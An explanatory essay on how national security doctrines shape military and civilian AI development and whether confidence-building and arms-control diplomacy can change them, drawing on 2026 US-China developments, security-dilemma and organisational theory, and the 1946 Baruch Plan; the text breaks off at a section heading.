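# How national security doctrines shape state AI development, and whether diplomacy can change them

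## What security doctrine, confidence-building and defence diplomacy are

A state's security doctrine consists of its official and working beliefs about what threatens it, how it should use force, and what capabilities it therefore needs. These beliefs matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A government that funds, buys or restricts AI for security reasons therefore also shapes civilian AI. Diplomats from rival states have tried for decades to make one another's military plans less dangerous, and since 2014 they have tried to do the same for military AI.

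In autumn 2026, doctrine and diplomacy seemed to point in different directions. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ten days later, two officials at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) sent out deadlines for building an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. They want it operating by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

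The two events need not conflict, because a military can field drones in huge numbers and still keep a person in charge of each attack. But as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until one does, outsiders can't tell whether it has affected the Pentagon's plans.

### Doctrine and its layers

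People use the word "doctrine" loosely for national strategy, for military doctrine proper, and for the rules on buying and using weapons.

A national strategy names and ranks threats, and lower-level officials cite it when they want something. In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, who heads the US military's regional headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command for that headquarters, smaller than and separate from the national one created later. U.S. Southern Command's announcement, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), links the unit to the president's National Security Strategy and the defense secretary's National Defense Strategy. These strategies may have prompted Donovan to create the command, but he could equally have wanted drones already and cited the strategies to justify it. We cannot tell which from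 the announcement alone.

Military doctrine in the narrow sense is guidance on how forces fight. The Pentagon's dictionary, as quoted by Navy Warfare Development Command (2001), defines doctrine as the fundamental principles that guide military forces in support of national objectives, and adds that it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". American military writers distinguish it from policy and strategy, which set the aims that doctrine helps forces pursue. The command also quoted an older definition from a 1915 article by a Lieutenant Commander Knox, who thought doctrine should let subordinate commanders act quickly, and in line with the commander-in-chief's intentions, without referring every decision upward. Knox meant delegation to people, and much of the present argument about autonomous weapons is over how far the same delegation may extend to software. The Chinese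 military expects what it calls "intelligentised warfare", in which AI shapes command, weapons and the tempo of operations.

How a weapon is defined can determine which rules apply to buying and using it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Experts disagree about how much Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on such weapons, should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include software that commands weapons and directs a force, as well as the drones and missiles themselves. Any program whose actions can lead to a death would then fall under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says that no one can agree on what the term means. States also differ on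 how to define "human control", the requirement that people decide, or can stop, a given use of force.

A government can change one of these layers without changing the others. A new president may rewrite the national strategy in a few months while officers keep training from the old manuals and buying from the old procurement lists.

### How doctrine reaches AI

Much of the AI that armed forces want comes from companies and universities, so doctrine can influence its development only indirectly. Governments have six main ways to do this.

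- Research funding steers scientists toward some problems and away from others. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cut its list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six, with applied AI among them, on the ground that the old list lacked the focus today's "threat environment" requires; the University of Arizona published an account of the memorandum.
- Procurement terms tell suppliers what they must build to win a contract. The order in Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put one manager over a portfolio that includes counter-drone systems and the software for autonomy and swarming.
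- Export controls deny a rival the inputs. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne reported.
- Secrecy limits who may see data, results and failures, sometimes to the military's own cost: according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Pentagon officials described their outdated classification procedures as endangering the department's mission.
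- Hiring creates a body of people whose careers depend on the technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new military specialties for autonomy together with the new command, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported.
- Pressure on companies runs from public criticism to legal compulsion. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, lets a US president make firms put defence orders ahead of other customers.

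A single decision by a country's leadership can change several of these levers at once. In June 2026, Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Such an order affects contracts, staffing and research. China coordinates the levers more deliberately through military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian technology and industry serve military needs and vice versa.

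### The tools of diplomacy

When one state takes these measures to feel safer, its rivals may feel less safe and respond in kind. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Diplomats have several tools for easing it, which differ in how much they require of a state.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons. For example, a state might tell its neighbour in advance about a large military exercise near their border. The exercise still goes ahead, but the neighbour is less likely to mistake it for an invasion. Another example, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, is the channel for reporting AI incidents that the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026. The channel would not restrain either side's AI and has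 no means of enforcement.

Arms control goes further and restricts what a state may have or do. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the same treaty, each side sent inspectors to the other's missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed.

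Specialists disagree about what counts as a confidence-building measure (CBM). *AI and International Stability* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes CBMs as actions to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. A state can take some of them alone. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses a broader definition that includes verification and military constraints among the historical instruments. The narrower definition is better for testing what diplomacy achieves. A limit on weapons directly requires states to change what they build, so counting limits as CBMs would attribute the effects of treaties to hotlines and advance notices.

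Defence diplomacy is the use of peacetime contact between defence ministries and armed forces, such as staff talks, visits and joint exercises, for political ends. Chinese warships joined RIMPAC, a large naval exercise that the United States hosts off Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation over its military build-up in the South China Sea. Both the invitation and its withdrawal were political signals, whatever the sailors learned from the exercises. Such contacts sometimes lead to a confidence-building measure (CBM), but often produce no written agreement.

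The effect of talks also depends on who takes part. In official talks, participants speak for their governments and can commit them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty body in Geneva, has hosted such talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. It works by consensus, so any one state can block a result, and delegates speak carefully because anything they say may count as a national position. In unofficial talks, which diplomats call "Track Two", scholars, retired officers and company researchers speak for themselves. They can suggest ideas that serving officials could not, but they cannot commit any government. Security experts from both China and the United States have called for guardrails on AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Such agreement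 affects doctrine only if someone persuades a ministry to act on it.

### Four levels of effect

Governments like to announce diplomatic successes, so announcements are a poor measure of them. The later cases all use the four-level scale below, which is based on where a change shows up.

| Level | What would show a change | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Rivals hold the talks they scheduled, send notices, and answer calls in a crisis | An announcement that a channel exists |
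| Operating conduct | Forces behave differently: fewer dangerous encounters at sea, or a person approving strikes that software used to launch | An order whose effects nobody outside can observe |
| Written doctrine | New wording in a strategy, manual or directive that binds the people who fight and buy | A leader's speech or a joint statement |
| Programmes and budgets | A state cancels, delays, shrinks or redesigns a weapon, against its own earlier plan | A budget request that the legislature has not passed |

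These effects need not occur in order. Two navies can agree to keep their distance while both go on building ships, and a ministry can rewrite a directive that its forces then ignore. A measure can also succeed if it affects only communication. Lonergan points out that the AI incident channel was not designed to change the balance of power. If it prevents one accidental clash, it will have been worth setting up. But the claim that diplomacy reshapes doctrine needs evidence of the effects in the lower half of the table.

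For AI, operating conduct is probably the hardest level to observe. Radar shows how far apart two ships are, but an outsider has far less evidence of whether a person or a program chose a target. Even insiders can lack information about autonomous weapons. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter about Directive 3000.09 whether anyone had briefed American allies on such weapons in, or passing through, their territory. A foreign negotiator, who has less access than a senator, has little hope of checking how the weapons select targets.

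Budgets are easier to read, at least in countries that publish them. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. With an increase of more than two hundredfold planned, any effect of diplomacy would have to show up as a smaller sum than planned, or as money moved toward keeping people in control. However, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the money to start the Autonomous Warfare Command depends on a budget bill whose passage is in doubt. If the command opens late, the delay will more likely be due to Congress than to anything Trump and Xi agreed.

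### The problem of cause

The same problem arises at every level, because a change that follows diplomacy may have another cause. Suppose that in 2027 the US government adopts a firm rule that a person must authorise every lethal strike. The rule would come after the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and diplomats would no doubt claim credit for it. Yet *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported in June 2026, five months before that meeting, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) the following month. The rule could come from that bill without any help from Beijing.

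Sometimes one event causes both the talks and the restraint. CNAS connects much of the superpowers' arms control to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which had shown them how real the risk of escalation was. Leaders frightened by a crisis may install a hotline and also tell their forces to be careful, and observers may then credit the hotline with restraint that the fear caused. Selection is also a problem. Governments most readily sign agreements to do what they already intended, so perfect compliance may show only that an agreement required very little.

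Timing alone is weak evidence that talks changed a state's policy. The evidence is stronger if the state had a written plan before the talks and departed from it afterwards, particularly if it gave something up by doing so. The best evidence is minutes, internal memoranda or memoirs that show officials picking up an idea from the other side and arguing for it at home. Where the archives are still closed, comparison can help. If a state holds back the weapons it discussed with a rival but keeps building similar ones that it did not discuss, a tight budget is a poor explanation, because it would have limited both. Most internal records on military AI are too new or too secret to consult, so judgements about the 2020s deserve less confidence than those about the 1970s.

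Observers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that talks failed because a budget rose, when the build-up may have been even larger without them. Since nobody can count the weapons a state never ordered, the closest substitute is again an earlier plan. Without one, it is very hard to tell whether the talks limited the build-up or had no effect.

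## Why states fit new technology to old doctrines: explanations since 1950

To judge whether talks changed a doctrine, we need some idea of what else shapes doctrines. Scholars have argued about this since 1950, mostly with armies, navies and nuclear missiles in mind, and their explanations differ widely in how much they suggest diplomacy can achieve. Reassurance might slow a government that is building a weapon because it fears a rival. It would probably do less if the government is building the weapon because its air force has always wanted one, since the rival's diplomats aren't talking to the air force.

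### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, but Herz thought the problem was as old as human society and arose wherever rival groups had no higher authority to protect them from one another. In his account, groups keep arming even if nobody wants a war, and because no group ever feels entirely safe, the process has no natural end.

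In this process, officials see a new technology as something the rival might get first. If they already fear an invasion or a surprise missile attack, they will ask how the technology affects that danger long before they ask what else it could do. They fund whoever offers answers to these questions, which come from the old doctrine.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 as an example. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He concluded that Germany ran no comparable risk. But the Germans knew that the British fleet could seize their colonies and overseas trade in any quarrel.

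Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing finds the same pattern in AI. Xiao (2025) points out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that no binding worldwide treaty governs the technology, and that the United States and China doubt each other's intentions. The United States tightens export controls and screens investment in the name of national security, and China sees this as an effort to hold it back. The argument is persuasive, though all the security measures Xiao lists are American. An American scholar could draw up a similar list of Chinese measures, starting with military-civil fusion.

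A serious objection to Herz is that some states are aggressive. Even an official who understands the security dilemma doesn't know whether a given rival is frightened or greedy, and guessing wrong can be disastrous. Jervis thought the British guessed wrong in the 1930s. They blamed the First World War partly on needless suspicion, and so treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

Scholars also disagree about whether diplomats can ease the dilemma. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who developed a very similar idea at about the same time as Herz, saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming mutual suspicion, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008). Jervis was more hopeful. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had told senators that only a country planning aggression could object to the new NATO alliance. By the 1970s many American officials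 accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36 percent of military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. So officials can learn that their own side looks frightening. Jervis used this shift to help explain détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, but he did not show that Soviet diplomats had caused the change in American views.

### Telling offence from defence

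Jervis asked, if Herz was right, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the security dilemma is much stronger in some conditions than in others, and that two variables matter most.

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Offence has the advantage when an army can destroy its opponent and take territory more easily than it can protect its own. The balance affects arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. It also affects crises because it determines whether a state should strike first or wait, given the forces it already has.

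Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forces that protect a country from forces that could invade its neighbour. If they look different, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening anyone, and an aggressor's weapons purchases reveal its intentions. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
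| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tempt both sides to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often be secure together. Most of history fits here. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can avoid menacing each other, but aggression may succeed. Purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been like this before 1914 if leaders had understood trenches and machine guns. |

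The interwar naval treaties were Jervis's strongest example of diplomats improving both sides' defences. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. This left the Japanese fleet too small to win far from home, while an American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without protected bases. On the four-level scale, the treaties affected programmes and budgets, and the effect lasted until Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s.

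Many people have doubted that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive types. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the interwar disarmament talks, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered its advancing troops. Jervis conceded that warships and tactical aircraft are very hard to classify, but maintained that some other weapons are easy. Fixed guns and fortresses, for example, cannot be used to occupy another country's capital. In general, the slower a weapon moves and the shorter the distance it can travel, the more defensive it is.

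Offensive AI is hard to distinguish from defensive AI. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair a network or break into someone else's. A program that recognises aircraft in camera images can guide a missile defending a city or a drone attacking an airfield. The offensive and defensive versions may be identical, so studying the program would reveal little about its owner's intentions.

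Software is also hard to inspect. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could watch workers destroy a missile and be confident it was gone. But if inspectors confirmed that a drone waits for human approval before it fires, an engineer could later remove that step with a software update. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the code continuously, but they might then learn how to defeat the drone, so its owner would have good reason to refuse. Data centres and drone factories are easier to observe, though observers would learn more about their capacity than about their purpose.

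The offence-defence balance for AI is unclear. Cheap drones can destroy an invader's tanks, but a large swarm of them can also exhaust a defender's missiles. Even after several years of analysis, Jervis could not reach a firm judgement about the anti-tank missiles of 1973, so confidence about AI seems premature. Military AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but its column is unknown.

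When offensive and defensive weapons look alike, Jervis expected states to judge each other by how much they spend. By that measure, a planned two-hundredfold increase in the Pentagon's budget for autonomous warfare would look alarming, whatever the drones are for. But Jervis also warned that a heavy spender may be insecure, and that matching its spending would then make things worse.

Negotiators can still limit AI weapons through their hardware. They could restrict the range of armed drones, or where states base them, without inspecting the software. But they would also have to consider systems that are not weapons. Jervis argued that missile submarines help keep the peace because each side can retaliate after any attack, and that the means of hunting them undermine this. By the same logic, an unarmed AI system that located submarines could be more threatening than an armed drone.

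Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that states design AI around their own ideas of deterrence, and that these ideas differ. Russian doctrine defines "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military measures. Western governments mean something different by deterrence. An AI system that advises one side's commanders could therefore mistake a routine Russian signal for preparation for an attack, or the reverse, while working as its designers intended. Even full access to a rival's software might not reveal what the software is for. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and does not show how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, but it suggests that diplomats could at least compare what each side means by its terms.

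### A game with numbers

Planners sometimes reason about rivals much as a game theorist would. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

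Suppose two states must each decide whether to accelerate or restrain their military AI programmes. The payoffs below are for one state, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Jervis used a version called the Stag Hunt. Both states like mutual restraint best, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and acceleration is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as acceleration if 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

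A state that sees a 0.5 chance of the other state showing restraint will accelerate, because it expects a payoff of 2.5 from accelerating and only 2 from restraint. If a briefing or an observer visit raises its estimate to 0.8, the expected payoff is 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for acceleration. The best theoretical case for confidence-building measures is that better information can change a state's choice in this way without changing either state's aims or limiting any weapons.

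A state can also make itself less vulnerable, so that it could survive being cheated and catch up later. If this raised the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma more than anything else.

If the payoff for accelerating alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would most like to race ahead while the other holds back. A state does at least as well by holding back only if 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by accelerating and 4 by holding back, so more information about the rival would not change its choice.

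A penalty can change this. If accelerating carries an expected penalty of c, the threshold becomes p ≥ 2 − c. An expected penalty of 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.6, but if it is below 1, accelerating remains the better choice however much the two sides trust each other. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so a 70 percent chance of losing 2 gives 1.4. If software is so hard to inspect that the chance falls to 35 percent, the loss has to double to 4 to have the same effect.

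The rival can also impose the penalty. Suppose two states choose each year whether to accelerate, and both know that one acceleration will end restraint for good. A state that accelerates gains 1 unit this year and loses 2 in every later year. It will hold back if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. Jervis recommended breaking large bargains into series of small ones for a similar reason, since each side then risks little at any step and can see whether the other has kept its word. Future losses deter a state only if it expects the rivalry to continue. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a permanent lead has no such reason to hold back, and much of the disagreement among today's schools of thought on AI diplomacy is about whether that expectation is right.

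The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these payoffs for the United States or China. The table also represents each state as a single actor, but in a real state the general who wants the programme, the treasury official who has to pay for it and the diplomat who would trade it away might each assign different payoffs.

### Organisations and their routines

Graham Allison had made that complaint about theories of foreign policy nine years before Jervis's article. His *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) described a government as a loose collection of organisations, each with its own budget, priorities and routines. In this account, leaders choose mostly among things the organisations already know how to do.

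Allison gave a different reason for fitting new technology to old doctrine. An organisation prepares for a few standard scenarios and buys equipment for them. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for instance, designed its planes and trained its pilots for combat against enemy aircraft. In limited wars such as Vietnam, ground troops were more likely to need close air support, but this had little effect on the scenario. Allison also observed that organisations usually spend a windfall on more of what they already planned to buy. If Congress approves $54 billion for autonomous warfare, much of it may go to familiar kinds of aircraft and boats with new software. Allison thought large changes were more likely when leaders who wanted change controlled the extra money, or after long budget cuts or an undeniable disaster.

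Allison added another explanation, which he called bureaucratic politics. Senior officials have different jobs to protect and see the problem differently, so they bargain, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

The main case was the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962. President Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to the island so that Soviet leaders would have more time to think before their ships met American ones. Published histories reported that the Navy protested and then obeyed. Allison compared the reported positions and times of ship interceptions and concluded that the line had stayed roughly where the Navy first put it, about 500 miles out, though he admitted that any account of its position had to be somewhat speculative. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the head of the Navy how it would handle the first interception, the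 admiral waved the manual of Navy regulations and said it was all in there. If an American president watching hour by hour could not easily move a line of ships, a foreign negotiator should not expect a signed agreement alone to change military practice.

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that Allison had understated presidents' responsibility for policy. A president appoints the heads of the departments, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss anyone who resists. Officials also don't reliably defend their departments. During the missile crisis McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, was among the more cautious advisers, and two of the most influential, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president personally. Krasner also pointed to Nixon's visit to China in 1972, which no one would have expected from a theory of slow-moving routines.

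*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes 1994) also provides statistical evidence against Allison. The US Navy's aviators, submariners and surface sailors compete for money, and the chief of naval operations always comes from one of these groups. Rhodes found that the chief's background did not affect the share of the Navy's procurement budget that went to aircraft between fiscal years 1956 and 1988. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias toward aviation, yet aircraft received 34.5 percent under him and 35.5 percent under the previous three chiefs, a negligible difference. Ideas about what a navy is for predicted the composition of the fleet better than officers' interests did, even though procurement is where one would most expect those interests to win.

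Bureaucratic politics may still matter at lower levels. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that presidents dominate in setting the agenda, choosing among options and handling crises, while bureaucratic politics best explains how mid-level careerists behave and how options get written. So even if two presidents agree at a summit that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, staff far below them will still decide what the operator's screen shows and how many seconds the operator has to object. Diplomats who want to affect those details need to include technical staff in the talks. Some of those staff may be willing, because organisations dislike uncertainty and, as Allison noted, accept conventions even with enemies to make the world more predictable.

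### The preference for attack

Three books and articles published in 1984 asked why armed forces so often choose to attack when defence would serve their country better.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that officers resist innovation and favour offensive doctrines, because these let them follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and justify larger budgets and more independence. But when civilian leaders feel seriously threatened from abroad, they examine the armed forces more closely and force changes. British airmen in the 1930s wanted bombers, but from late 1937 ministers made them give priority to fighters, which together with radar won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

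Other scholars give the officers more credit. Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that senior British airmen had been working on air defence for years before the ministers stepped in. The Naval War College's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (1994) tested several theories of military innovation on new cases, and no theory did better than the rest.

If Posen is right, foreign governments can influence a rival's doctrine only through its civilian leaders, who pay most attention to doctrine when they are afraid. Talks that calm these leaders may therefore leave the armed forces to their old preferences. Frightened leaders are not necessarily cautious, either. Trump's order of June 2026 was a civilian intervention meant to make the military adopt AI faster.

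Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* traces the preference for attack to the interests of particular institutions. French officers before 1914 worried that republican politicians would replace their professional army with one made up mostly of reservists. Reservists could defend a fortified line, but officers believed that only long-trained regulars could carry out an attack, so a doctrine of attack was also an argument for keeping the army as it was. In August 1914 the French army followed that doctrine, attacked in Lorraine and suffered enormous losses. The book makes similar arguments about Germany and Russia.

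In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) focused more on the consequences of believing that attack is easy. He argued that leaders who believe this react faster and more strongly to threatening moves, because a small delay could be fatal. They also keep more secrets, because an enemy who learned their plans could do more damage. If governments come to believe that AI favours whoever strikes first, they will hide their systems just when inspectors and observers most need to see them.

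The First World War is the central case for both Snyder and Van Evera, but historians have since revised their account of it. *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (Lieber 2007) draws on this newer research to argue that German leaders had no plan for a quick victory, understood what modern war would be like, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. If that is right, the war was closer to a deliberate German choice, and Jervis loses his best example of a doubly dangerous world. The theory also has support beyond 1914. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) also examined ancient China, the United States since 1789 and a longer period of European history, and found that war was more likely when conquest was easy.

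Diplomats can do more about a mistaken belief than about an institutional interest. Joint studies or war games might persuade planners that a surprise attack with AI weapons would fail, and advance notice of exercises gives nervous leaders time to check whether an attack is coming. But casualty estimates from a German colleague would not have changed the mind of a French general who supported an offensive doctrine to save the professional army.

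### Military culture

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) challenged the idea that armed forces naturally prefer to attack. The same French army that Snyder had described chose a cautious, defensive doctrine after the First World War. In Kier's account, politicians on the left distrusted a professional army and wanted citizens to serve briefly, and in 1928 parliament cut compulsory service to one year. French officers assumed that men with so little training could only fight from prepared positions under close control, so they did not seriously consider attacking with them. Kier argues that an army's culture, meaning its shared assumptions about soldiers and war, limits which doctrines its officers can imagine.

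Culture is difficult to observe apart from the doctrine it supposedly explains. France also had fewer people than Germany, had lost well over a million men in the First World War, and needed time for Britain to send help. A planner with no cultural assumptions might have chosen defence for those reasons, which is largely how Posen explained the French case. Kier's argument is strongest where a country's strategic position stayed the same and its officers' assumptions differed. Rhodes offers some support, finding that ideas explained the US Navy's choices better than interests did.

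Culture could affect how armies use AI in ways that budgets would not reveal. Two armies might buy identical software, one to let junior officers act without waiting for orders and the other to let headquarters watch them. Both would think they had adopted the new technology, but each would have used it to reinforce the style of command it already believed in.

If Kier is right, written agreements will have little effect until officers' assumptions change, which could take the length of a career. Staff college exchanges, joint exercises and long-running talks between the same specialists would then matter more than summits. Such contacts are cheap, but their effects are slow and very hard to separate from other influences on an officer over twenty years. The best-known test is the change in Soviet military doctrine under Mikhail Gorbachev, in which historians can trace some of the ideas from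 person to person.

### Declaring something a threat

All these explanations assume that a state's leaders know what counts as a security problem. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an issue becomes a security problem, a process they call securitisation. A speaker with authority, usually a political leader, presents the issue as an existential threat to something the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or emergency spending. An issue can also move back into ordinary politics, which Wæver called desecuritisation.

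Wæver applied the idea to Cold War Europe. Communist governments in Eastern Europe excused censorship and arrests by treating dissent as a threat to the state's survival. When West Germany accepted the postwar borders in the early 1970s, those governments had less reason to feel threatened from outside and found it harder to justify repression in the name of security.

Thierry Balzacq objected in 2005 that Buzan and Wæver put too much weight on the words. Whether people believe a warning depends on who they are, what they already fear and what is happening around them. A warning about missiles, for example, will persuade more people if the missiles exist. It is therefore hard to show that the framing caused a policy when a real danger could have caused both.

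The framing probably has more influence than usual with AI, because few voters or legislators can judge the danger themselves. Officials can describe the same chatbot as a consumer product or a strategic asset, and calling it a strategic asset makes export controls or military funding easier to defend. Once AI is classified as a national security issue, security officials handle it and bring their existing doctrines to it.

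This explanation gives diplomats more scope than any other to act through words alone. Xiao recommends that Washington and Beijing stop describing their competition as existential, agree on a few areas too sensitive for cooperation, and then avoid expanding them. The two governments could try this without inspecting any software. It would be politically difficult for their leaders at home, however, because a politician who had won a large budget by warning of a race for survival would have to explain why the country can now safely slow down.

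## Nuclear-age diplomacy and military doctrine, 1946 to 1991

American and Soviet diplomats argued for forty-five years about weapons that their armed forces considered essential. Historians can now read some of the cables, memoirs and meeting notes from both sides, so the Cold War is the best case for studying how talks affect military doctrine. The results ranged from a plan that changed neither side's arsenal to the withdrawal of tank divisions.

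### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a twelve-member United Nations commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. The United States then had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. He thought this would make cheating easy to spot, because anyone other than the authority whom inspectors found making bomb material would be breaking the law, whatever the material was for.

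Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties for violators were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape those penalties. Baruch took most of the plan from an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but insisted on adding enforcement. The report had deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

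Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls. Soviet leaders could see that Baruch's order would require them to open their mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs and helped decide when the controls were good enough. American leaders saw that they would have to give up their bombs in return for a promise if they accepted Gromyko's order. According to the United Nations record of a later General Assembly debate, the American side's main argument was that no inspection system would be stronger than governments' good faith as long as those governments kept the dangerous plants and materials.

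The talks changed what Soviet diplomats said. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to their delegation, warned Moscow that the diplomats seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him add international inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed two days later. The historian David Holloway describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and nothing in the cables suggests that he considered slowing it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

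The commission approved Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko complained that removing the veto violated the UN Charter, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because he could still veto it in the Security Council. The commission met more than 200 times before it reported an impasse in 1948, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year.

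Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because neither government seems to have been ready to forgo the bomb. Stalin's crash programme suggests that he did not prefer a world without it, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way. The usual explanation for the failure is the dispute over the order of inspection and disarmament, which delegates argued about most. A cleverer sequence of small steps might have helped if both governments had wanted a world without the bomb. As it was, the plan had no effect beyond communication.

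### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

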